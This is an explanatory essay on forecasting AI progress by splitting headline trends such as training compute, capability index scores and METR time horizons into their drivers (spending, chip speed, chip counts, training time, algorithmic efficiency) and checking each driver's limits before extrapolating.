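# Breaking AI progress trends into their drivers before extrapolating them

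## The three curves and what it means to extend them

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by continuing the path it has followed so far. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on it heavily, and they often start from one of three curves: the amount of computation used to train the largest models, a score that combines many tests of ability, or the length of task that an AI agent can finish. Each curve is a headline trend, meaning a single published line of AI progress over time. Its drivers are quantities whose own growth makes up part of the trend's growth, such as the money companies spend on computing and the speed of the chips they buy. Each driver grows for its own reasons. To decompose a trend is to identify its drivers, measure how fast each has grown, judge how long each can continue, and combine the results into a forecast.

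### The curves as they stand

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs and results of AI development, estimates that the image-recognition network AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012, OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ in March 2023, and xAI's Grok 4 took 5.0 × 10²⁶ in July 2025. Grok 4 is the largest entry in the group's table, which ends in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew 4.4x a year across 428 notable models released since 2010. The regression published alongside that figure gives 4.7x, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3x to 5.2x.

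"Notable" models are a wider category than "frontier" models, which are the largest or most capable of their day. The regression includes both Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which came out two days later and used about 170 times less compute. Release date accounts for only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of training compute. A forecast of the frontier needs the trend for the models that used the most compute at each date, which can have a different slope. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, for instance, compute rose 24-fold in 28 months, or about 3.9x a year.

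The next curve shows results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A capability index is a single score estimated from many benchmarks. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, up from the previous high of 169. GPT-4 as released in March 2023 scores 126. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Among models without that training, the rate was 6 points a year.

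The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates it from success rates on tasks that come mostly from software work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures measure task difficulty, though people often read them as the time an AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

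### Doubling times, growth factors and log plots

These rates come in different units, so some arithmetic is necessary before anyone can compare them. The growth factor of a quantity is the multiple by which it grows in a year. The doubling time is how long it takes to double. A quantity that doubles every T months goes through 12/T doublings in a year, so:

growth factor = 2^(12/T), and in the other direction T = 12 / log₂(growth factor)

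With T = 7, the exponent is 1.71 and the growth factor is about 3.3x; with T = 3.6, they are 3.33 and about 10x. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, which is easy to miss when both doubling times are only a few months.

The table below converts four published rates. The figure for new computing capacity comes from Bogaart and colleagues, and the figure for data centers comes from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The other two are the compute and time-horizon trends already described.

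| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth factor | Growth over two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New AI computing capacity added per quarter | 9 months | 2.5x | 6x |
| Record computing capacity of a single data center | 7 months | 3.3x | 11x |
| Training compute of notable models | 5.6 months | 4.4x | 19x |
| Time horizon, METR's November 2026 rate | 3.6 months | 10x | 100x |

Exponential growth is hard to show on an ordinary chart. With Grok 4 at the top, GPT-4 would sit about 4% of the way up and AlexNet would be indistinguishable from zero. A log plot spaces its vertical axis by ratios, so the step from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ is as tall as the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Anything with a constant growth factor then appears as a straight line, and a larger factor makes the line steeper. The ECI is already close to straight on an ordinary axis because it rises by a roughly constant number of points a year.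 Extending it therefore means adding 14 points for each year, rather than multiplying by a factor such as 4.4.

Log plots make errors look small. On a chart that spans nine powers of ten, a factor-of-two error moves a point by about 3% of the chart's height.

If every measurement is too high by the same factor, the trend line moves up but its slope doesn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026) found roughly this pattern in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* after carrying the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress, which is tolerable in a forecast of several years. The slope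 could still be wrong if more skilled people timed the harder tasks, and the public data are not enough to settle this.

### Naive extrapolation

Naive extrapolation means extending a headline trend at its past rate without asking what produced that rate. It needs a starting value, a rate and a date. Starting from Grok 4's 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, growth of 4.4x a year gives about 10²⁸ FLOP in July 2027. An ECI record of 174 in November 2026 becomes 188 a year later, and a time horizon of 27 hours becomes about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

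The method takes little work, and anyone can check it. A reader who disagrees with the forecast can see which of the three inputs to dispute, which is harder with most elaborate models. The method has also worked for long stretches. Training compute has followed a roughly straight line on a log plot since 2010, through several changes of chip and model design. METR compared possible shapes for the time horizon trend using models from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date).

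The ECI offers a recent example of how far an extrapolation can miss. Epoch AI fitted a line to the thirteen reasoning models that had set a record by June 2026. Extended to 12 November, the line gives 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2, released three days earlier, scored 174, at the very top of the interval. At 14 points a year, that six-point gap puts the model roughly five months ahead of the line. Epoch AI had changed its scoring method in the meantime, but that moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. A single result at the edge of a 90% interval is weak evidence that the trend has broken, but it is a reason to examine the drivers behind the trend.

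The choice of which past rate to extend can matter more than the scatter around the trend line. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The leading model's horizon was about five hours, and horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster than the long-run one (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In February, a new model's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, and by March her guess for the end of the year was over 100. The February estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so that estimate alone did not require such a large revision. She also cited AI agents that had built a compiler and a browser.

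Starting from the same five hours, a seven-month doubling time gives about 16 hours after a year, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 50. Both rates fit parts of the same curve, and extending a straight line does not help choose between them. METR's later figure of 27 hours does not confirm either of Cotra's guesses, because it is based on different tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the more basic objection that the time horizon is a poor guide to real work, however well one extends it. At an 80% success rate, he calculates, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as the ones he derives from OpenAI's data on its own internal use of AI, and 41 times as long as those from Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap were constant, real work would follow the same line some 18 months late at the current pace. Naam argues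 that the gap is widening, in which case no fixed delay would correct the forecast. His METR-side figures are converted from ECI scores, so the exact ratios are less reliable than the direction. Even so, a forecaster has to specify whether the line is meant to predict horizons on METR's scale or on real work.

The error bars of a fitted trend don't properly capture any of this uncertainty. Over five years, the interval of 4.3x to 5.2x per year for training compute compounds to growth of roughly 1,500-fold to 3,800-fold. That range reflects uncertainty about the past rate but not the possibility that the rate will change.

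### A straight line with a stop hidden in it

A toy example shows why such a change can be impossible to see in the past curve. Suppose a headline trend is the product of three drivers, A, B and C, and each grows 1.6x a year. The product grows 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6, or about 4.1x a year. After year 3, C stays at the level it has reached, so the product grows 1.6 × 1.6, or about 2.6x a year.

| Year | A and B, each | C | Product | Naive extrapolation from year 3 |
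| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | – |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 17 | – |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 69 | 69 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 176 | 281 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 4.1 | 450 | 1,153 |
| 6 | 16.8 | 4.1 | 1,153 | 4,722 |

On a log plot, years 0 to 3 form a perfectly straight line. A forecaster at year 3 could fit that line with no error, but extrapolating it would give a forecast that is too high by a factor of 1.6 one year later and 4.1 three years later. Each level takes 1.5 times as long to reach as forecast, so the level predicted for two years out arrives in three.

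Fitting a more sophisticated curve would not have helped. A logistic curve, for example, starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. METR rejects it for the time horizon partly because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and partly because small differences in the early, exponential-looking data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Predicting where C will stop requires studying C itself.

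Quite different growth rates in A, B and C could also have produced the same three years of data. If C alone had grown 4.1x a year while A and B stayed flat, the product would have looked identical, but growth would have ended completely when C stopped growing. So we can't tell from the past curve alone when growth will slow or by how much.

A new driver can also speed up the trend without warning. Adding a fourth driver that grows 1.6x a year raises the growth of the product from 4.1x to 6.6x a year. Something like this may be happening now, as AI systems do part of the research that produces their successors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR assessment of Anthropic, which concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own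 research work probably explained most of the acceleration. A trend line fitted to earlier years would miss almost all of that acceleration.

### The drivers

The drivers of training compute are fairly tangible. Spending determines how many chips a developer can use. Better hardware performs more operations per chip, or per dollar spent on chips. Training time is how long the chips run on one model.

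The ECI and the time horizon depend on all of these and on several other factors. One is algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. Another is inference compute, the compute a trained model uses when it works on a task. A model that thinks for longer can score higher with no change in its training. Changing which tasks, benchmarks or models are included can also change a score or its slope even when no model has improved, which is called a composition effect.

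Extending any of the three curves raises the questions of what has driven it and whether those drivers will keep growing. *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extended the trends in compute, power and data to the end of the decade, looked for bottlenecks and judged each one likely to be surmountable. The growth in spending shows why it is worth checking for limits. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has been growing 4x a year, by the estimate in Epoch AI's overview, and was running at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Two more years at that growth rate would take it to about $640 billion a year.

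## Writing a curve as a combination of drivers

Money spent on computing raises a benchmark score through several steps, and a decomposition starts by writing those steps as equations. For one developer in one year:

training compute = compute budget × share spent on training × FLOP per dollar

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

score = f(effective compute)

Effective compute is the amount of compute a training run would have needed to get the same result with the methods of an earlier base year. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled since the base year, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. Researchers fit the function f to data on real models.

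### From a budget to a score

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of the models it released, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers.

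FLOP per dollar depends on a chip's peak speed, the fraction of that peak it reaches in practice, and its rental price. At 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 25% utilization and $2.25 an hour, all in line with Denain and Wu's assumptions for the Chinese companies, a dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI's $480 million would then have bought roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spread over all the models it released. This estimate is rough, partly because experiments leave chips idle more often than final training runs do. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer FLOP, so experiments make up a larger share of spending than of compute.

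The budget also needs a clear definition. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That money also pays for serving customers, so a calculation that starts from it has to include the share that goes to research. Shares like this can fall while the budget grows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* describes a period when training runs grew more slowly while companies kept building data centers.

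For the last link, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a curve to 809 language models released between 2022 and early 2025, excluding reasoning models. They corrected scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, for guessing, then converted each score y into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). Ten times as much training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That raises a model's score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%, so a decomposition in percentage points would depend heavily on where the model started.

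We can also use the fitted curve to express other improvements as equivalent increases in compute. At equal compute, models from the last third of the period had log-odds 0.69 higher than those from the first third. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79, the gain in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, gives 0.88 powers of ten, so shared progress in methods had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute.

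### Growth in a product

When drivers multiply, their growth factors multiply too, so the logarithms of the growth factors add up. With gᵢ as the growth factor of driver i, its share of the total growth is:

share of driver i = log(gᵢ) / [log(g₁) + log(g₂) + … + log(gₙ)]

Any base of logarithm gives the same answer. Percentage growth rates can also be added directly if they are small. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, splits the 1.7% annual growth in carbon dioxide emissions since the mid-19th century into 1% from population and 2% from income per person, minus 1% from falling energy use per unit of output and minus 0.3% from less carbon per unit of energy. AI's growth rates are far too high for that shortcut. If two drivers each grow 100% a year, their product grows 300%, while adding the rates would give 200%.

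Here is the formula applied to made-up but plausible growth factors for one year:

| Driver | Growth factor | Natural log | Share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research compute budget | 3.0x | 1.10 | 49% |
| Share spent on final training | 0.8x | −0.22 | −10% |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3x | 0.26 | 12% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.0x | 1.10 | 49% |
| Effective compute | 9.4x | 2.24 | 100% |

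A driver's share is the fraction of the slope on a log plot that would disappear if that driver stopped growing and the others carried on as before. If the budget stayed flat, effective compute would grow 3.1x a year instead of 9.4x, and the line would be about half as steep. A shrinking driver has a negative share, so the other shares add up to more than 100%.

Using logarithms makes a large difference over long periods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that between 2014 and 2023 training compute grew about a million-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 22,000-fold, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Comparing a million with 22,000 directly would give compute 98% of the credit for that growth, while the log-share formula gives it 58%.

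The formula always makes the shares add up to 100%, even when the drivers don't account for all the growth. When Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the three drivers it used for training compute, their growth factors multiplied to about 3.6x a year, while training compute grew 4.2x. About 9% of the growth in log terms was missing because the data for each driver covered a different set of models. Using only models with data on all three drivers brought the product to 4.3x. A forecaster should therefore compare the sum of the logs with the log of the measured total before calculating any shares.

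A mix shift, meaning a change in the drivers' shares of growth, requires at least one driver to speed up or slow down, but the headline trend may not show it. Suppose the budget's growth falls from 3x to 2x a year while algorithmic efficiency's growth rises from 2x to 3x. The product of the two still grows 6x a year, which is a straight line on a log scale, but most of the growth now comes from algorithmic efficiency, which has a different limit.

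### Growth in a sum

Some quantities are sums. For example, the training compute of a reasoning model is the compute for pre-training (learning to predict text from a very large collection) plus the compute for reinforcement learning. A sum's growth factor over a year is the average of its parts' growth factors, weighted by their sizes at the start of the year. A small part can therefore grow extremely fast for some time with little effect on the total.

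Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 unit for reinforcement learning, and that each year the first amount doubles while the second grows tenfold. Suppose the developer has 225 units in total, and that this total also doubles every year.

| Year | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Total | Growth of total | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – | 225 |
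| 1 | 200 | 10 | 210 | 2.1x | 450 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 2.4x | 900 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 3.6x | 1,800 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 3,600 | 2.0x | 3,600 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 4,000 | 7,200 | 2.0x | 7,200 |

Reinforcement learning supplies 9 of the 109 units added in the first year and 900 of the 1,300 added in the third. This shift raises the total's growth rate even though each part grows at a constant rate. In year 3 the total reaches the budget, and from then on reinforcement learning can only double each year unless the developer moves compute from pre-training. A forecaster who extended the latest growth of 3.6x would predict about 23,000 units in year 5, more than three times the correct total.

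Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* described a real case of this in 2025. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as its predecessor o1, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's R1, a similar model to o1, had used about 20% as much compute for reasoning training (reinforcement learning) as for pre-training. Starting from 20%, one tenfold increase makes reasoning training twice as large as pre-training. Epoch AI expected such increases to reach the limit on total training compute perhaps within a year, after which reasoning training could grow only as fast as the total, about 4x a year.

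The bend in a sum follows a general rule. Let wᵢ be each part's current share of the total and rᵢ its continuous growth rate, the natural log of its growth factor. On a log plot the total has a slope of r = Σwᵢrᵢ. Each part's share changes at the rate rᵢ − r, so the slope itself rises at this rate:

dr/dt = Σwᵢ(rᵢ − r)²

The right-hand side is the variance of the growth rates, weighted by size. A variance can't be negative, so the total's growth rate can't fall as long as every part keeps its own rate. In the example, the slope rises at 0.03 per year at the start, too slowly to notice, and at 0.41 per year by year 2. The bend is sharpest when the two parts are equal in size. After that, without a budget, the line would straighten out again at the faster part's rate.

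The same problem arises in biology. *Simultaneous growth of two cancer cell lines evidences variability in growth rates* (Hamon, Tosolini and colleagues, 2014) shows that if growth rates vary within a population, the log of its size gains a term equal to half the variance of those rates times the square of the elapsed time. This is exact for normally distributed rates and approximate otherwise. A straight line fitted to the log of population size is therefore steeper over a later window than over an earlier one of the same length. The paper's experiment supports this less firmly than the mathematics does, because the faster of the two cell lines showed no significant curvature when grown alone.

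COVID-19 gives a larger example. Burghardt, Guo and Lerman (2022), in *Unequal impact and spatial aggregation distort COVID-19 growth rates*, found that infections in the spring of 2020 grew faster in Los Angeles County as a whole than in most of its neighborhoods, because the neighborhoods where infections grew fastest came to dominate the count. The county's growth rate was correct for the total but overstated growth in a typical neighborhood.

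### Accounting and causation

If FLOP per dollar means total FLOP divided by total dollars, the equation for training compute is true by definition. Such an equation is called an accounting identity, and it shows how a total's past growth divides among its drivers. But a forecaster usually wants to know what would happen to the total if one driver changed. That is a causal question, and the answer depends on how the other drivers respond.

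Climate researchers have used an identity of this kind, the Kaya identity, for decades. It expresses carbon dioxide emissions as population × income per person × energy per unit of income × carbon per unit of energy. The IPCC warns that these four terms are neither fundamental driving forces nor generally independent of one another. For example, *The Global Kaya Identity* (2014), a blog post by an author of a later IPCC chapter, notes that a 1% rise in income per person may go with a less than 1% rise in emissions, because energy use per unit of income tends to fall as people get richer.

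Large buyers of AI compute can push up its price. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of an hour on a GPU, the usual type of AI chip, had risen about 30% that year, and names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. If a developer doubles its budget and prices rise 30% as a result, it gets about 1.5 times as much compute, not twice as much. The identity still holds exactly, but a fall in FLOP per dollar cancels part of the budget increase.

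Algorithmic efficiency may respond even more strongly, since developers find better methods by running experiments that use compute. Some methods also help more at larger scale, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that compute growth may account for most of the measured algorithmic progress. If so, a halt in compute growth would slow both drivers, and the log shares from past data would understate the slowdown.

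### Residuals, double counting and shared credit

Researchers often estimate algorithmic efficiency as a residual. They measure the growth in capability, subtract what compute explains, and attribute the rest to better methods. Economists have long estimated productivity the same way. Hulten's *Total Factor Productivity* (2001) repeats an older description of the productivity residual as a "measure of our ignorance", because it contains measurement errors and omitted variables along with real innovation. Hulten cites a study of the US electrical machinery industry in which technical innovation accounted for only 35% of the residual and economies of scale for 42%.

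The frontier comparison by Mertens and colleagues shows how an error ends up in the residual. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%). Their regression attributes +2.9 to compute, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to differences between developers and −1.3 to the residual, which covers the individual models. (The parts miss the total by 0.1 because of rounding.) Compute therefore explains more than 100% of the gain, and a large negative residual cancels the excess.

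That result depends on an estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used only as much as Grok 4, compute's contribution in the same regression would be +2.2 and the residual would shrink to −0.6. The result also depends on the slope, which is 0.47 instead of 0.79 for the larger half of the major developers' models. Using the lower slope would reduce the original +2.9 to +1.7. Mertens and colleagues still find that compute is the main driver at the frontier after removing the models with the least certain compute estimates, so I trust the ranking of the drivers more than their exact shares.

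In energy analysis, Boyd and Roop (2004) likewise warn that a decomposition may mean very little if its residual, the part the drivers don't explain, is large enough.

Double counting happens when one improvement is counted under two drivers. Switching to a less precise number format raised the peak speed of the chips in Denain and Wu's calculation by about half. An analyst could record this as more FLOP per dollar or as a better training method, but recording it as both would count the gain twice. Hulten describes a similar problem with research spending. The measured inputs already include the labor and equipment used for research, so part of the innovation they produce is already counted outside the residual.

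When drivers interact, the contribution assigned to each one also depends on the order in which they change. Suppose compute grows 4x and algorithmic efficiency 3x, so effective compute goes from 1 to 12, a gain of 11. If compute changes first, it adds 3 and algorithms add 8. If algorithms change first, they add 2 and compute adds 9. Nothing in the data favors either order. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages each driver's contribution over all possible orders, which gives compute 6 of the 11.

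Logarithms remove this problem for a pure product, since log 4 is the same whichever driver changes first. The problem returns when the final score is a more complicated function of the drivers. Ho and colleagues therefore used Shapley values to divide the credit for improvements in text prediction. Compute received 60% to 95%, compared with 58% in their simpler split of effective compute. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) took the same approach for image recognition and got similar results when it repeated the calculation in log-odds. Shapley values are a reasonable convention, but they don't predict what would happen if compute stopped growing. Ho and colleagues also warn that larger models and better algorithms tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate by any method.

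### Choosing a split

A curve can be correctly decomposed in many ways, but the most useful decompositions for forecasting separate drivers that face different limits. A developer's total compute, for instance, equals the world's AI compute times the developer's share of it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, multiplies growth of 2.25x a year in world compute by growth of 1.5x in the leading company's share, which gives 3.4x. By the log-share formula, a third of that growth comes from the rising share. A share that starts at 20% and grows 1.5x a year would reach its maximum of 100% in four years. A single trend line for the company's compute would hide this limit, which is nearer than the limits that factories, electricity and money place on world compute.

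Epoch AI gives a similar example for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. If they start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they would have about 80% within five years. Soon after that, their growth would have to fall to the world's rate unless the whole industry sped up.

Two drivers that share a limit can be treated as one, especially if the data on either are poor. Epoch AI left chip utilization out of its breakdown of training compute because it had estimates for only 22 models and the trend was small, about 1.1x a year. Burghardt and colleagues describe the general trade-off, in which combining data reduces noise and splitting them up reduces bias. A driver that nobody can measure independently of the headline trend adds little to a forecast, since its estimated growth is just the part of that trend left over after accounting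 for the other drivers.

A driver that is itself a sum should also be split into its parts. Pre-training compute and reinforcement learning compute grow at different rates and have partly different limits (reinforcement learning needs a supply of suitable problems, for example), so it is safer to project them separately and add the projections before multiplying by algorithmic efficiency.

### An example of the full chain

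In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecasting model that used most of this chain, based on a method it called the Direct Approach. The model estimated when someone could train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its central condition was:

A × I × F > T

A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency, I is the dollars invested in the largest training run, F is the FLOP per dollar, and T is the effective compute that transformative AI requires. The model uses T as a threshold in place of the scoring function. It starts from spending on a single training run, so it doesn't need a separate link for the share spent on training. Its starting values were $61 million for I and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for F. Their product is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

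Each driver had a limit of its own. Investment could not exceed a small fraction of world economic output, somewhere between 0.0137% and 1.46%, or roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the time. Algorithmic efficiency had a ceiling around five powers of ten above its starting level, with wide uncertainty, and gains from specialized hardware had a ceiling of 250x. For investment and algorithms, the model slowed growth gradually with this formula:

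capped value = limit × (1 − e^(−uncapped value / limit))

The formula lowers the uncapped trend by only 5% when the trend is at a tenth of the limit, and by 37% when it reaches the limit. The model ran the calculation many times with random values for the growth rates, the limits and T, and counted how often the product exceeded T by each year. With the default settings, the product exceeded T by 2030 in 57% of the runs. Epoch AI presented this as an illustration of what extrapolation implies rather than as its overall view.

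Writing out the drivers also makes mistakes easier to find. The main text of the model's description says spending grows by 146% to 246% a year, but the technical appendix uses an average of 63%, apparently left over from an earlier version. After five years, growth at the midpoint of the newer range gives about 20 times as much spending as growth at 63%.

The model's drivers do not affect one another, so higher spending doesn't raise chip prices, and more compute for experiments doesn't speed up algorithmic progress. Epoch AI called the model "fundamentally extrapolative" and contrasted it with more elaborate ones that represent the economic processes behind each trend.

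## Splitting training compute into chips, time and money

The Direct Approach model described a training run in dollars and FLOP per dollar. The same run also has a physical description:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × training time

A hypothetical training run that uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilization (40% of that peak) for 100 days performs about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could reach the same total in 50 days with either 20,000 of these chips or 10,000 chips that are twice as fast. All three runs have the same value on a chart of training compute, but they need different amounts of electricity, chip production and time.

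### More chips, faster chips, longer runs

Epoch AI measured three of these drivers for frontier models since 2018, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For each driver, it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the quantity over time, and the line's slope gives the growth factor. To see how much the results depend on which models are in the data, it ran a bootstrap, drawing 500 samples from the same list of models, allowing repeats, and refitting the lines to each sample. The ranges in the table cover the middle 80% of the bootstrap results, and the log shares follow from the median growth factors.

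| Driver | Growth factor | Range | Natural log | Share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 0.34 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 0.52 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 0.43 | 33% |
| Product of the three | 3.6x | – | 1.29 | 100% |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.2x | 3.7x to 4.6x | 1.43 | – |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

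Over five years, these rates multiply chip speed by 5.6, the number of chips by 14 and training time by 8.4. A run that took two weeks at the start would take almost four months after five years and more than two and a half years after ten. Training time has supplied about a third of the growth in training compute, but it will reach a limit fairly soon.

The ranking of the drivers is less certain than the shares suggest. The ranges for chips and training time mostly overlap, so the data don't firmly establish that chips contributed more. The results also depend on the starting year. With data from 2017 onward, speed per chip grows 1.6x a year, which is above the bootstrap range for the later start. If the other two growth factors stayed the same, the share from speed per chip would rise from 27% to 33%. The bootstrap range doesn't reflect this effect because a bootstrap only resamples the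 models already in the dataset.

The product of the three factors falls short of the total because each trend line is fitted to a somewhat different set of models. For instance, a developer may name the chip it used but not say how many. If the developers of the largest recent runs stopped publishing chip counts, the trend line for chip counts would be fitted mostly to smaller runs and would probably be too flat, even if every published count were correct. For models with data on all three drivers, the difference between the product's growth and the direct estimate was well within the noise.

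Utilization doesn't seem to explain the gap. Including its slow growth would bring the product of the separate factors to 4.0x, but the models with complete data show no shortfall even without it. In the few available estimates, utilization accounted for 7% of total growth, with a 90% interval from 0% to 12%, so leaving it out was reasonable for a study of the past. A forecast should at least cap utilization at 100%, since it can't go higher.

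### Money and what it buys

According to a 2024 Epoch AI estimate, the cost of training large-scale models has grown 2.4x a year. The estimate includes the share of the cluster's cost that falls within each run's training period. For example, a three-month run on a $1 billion cluster that lasts four years accounts for about $63 million of the cluster's cost. Roughly half of the training cost goes to GPUs and the rest to other hardware and energy.

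Running the cluster for six months would double the cost to $125 million, though the developer had bought nothing new. Writing out the cost shows why:

cost of the run = number of chips × cost per chip per second × training time

Dividing training compute by this cost cancels both the number of chips and the training time:

FLOP per dollar = peak speed per chip × utilization / cost per chip per second

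The split into money and FLOP per dollar counts both chips and time under money. In Epoch AI's physical estimates, the number of chips multiplied by training time grew 2.6x a year (1.69 × 1.53), slightly faster than cost. If both sets of estimates covered the same models, the cost of running one chip for an hour would have fallen about 7% a year. They don't cover exactly the same models, so this is only a rough check, but the two splits are compatible.

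Growth in FLOP per dollar is harder to pin down. Dividing 4.2x by 2.4x leaves 1.7x a year, which would attribute 61% of the growth in training compute to money and 39% to FLOP per dollar. However, Epoch AI estimates in its work on the frontier developers' share of world compute that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 2.4x by 1.3x gives only 3.1x a year. Better utilization, less precise number formats and mismatched samples could each account for some of the difference. A forecaster who combined the two published rates without checking them against the total would underestimate training compute by a factor of about four after five years.

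Three models from Epoch AI's cost data show how the balance has moved:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost (2023 dollars) | FLOP per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

Higher spending accounted for about 71% of the growth in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 80% from GPT-4 to Grok 4. These shares are approximate because the costs have only one significant figure. Comparisons between single models can also be very misleading. The same data list DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar, from October 2019, at 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP for $100,000, which would mean a dollar bought slightly more compute in 2019 than it did for Grok 4. OpenAI Five, another game-playing system, came out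 six weeks after AlphaStar and got about 1/65 as much compute per dollar.

The choice between the two splits depends on the question. The money split helps answer whether a developer can afford a run of a given size, while the physical split helps answer whether anyone can build a large enough cluster or wait long enough for the run to finish. If training time stopped growing, the physical split would show compute growth falling from 3.6x to 2.4x a year and make the cause obvious. The money split would show only that cost growth had fallen from 2.4x to about 1.6x a year, and a forecaster might mistakenly conclude that investors had become less willing to fund training.

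### How much of the budget goes into the final run

Both splits describe a run after the developer has decided how large to make it, but that decision also drives training compute. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. OpenAI also needs chips to serve its customers. According to Epoch AI, the company divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving its products in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024.

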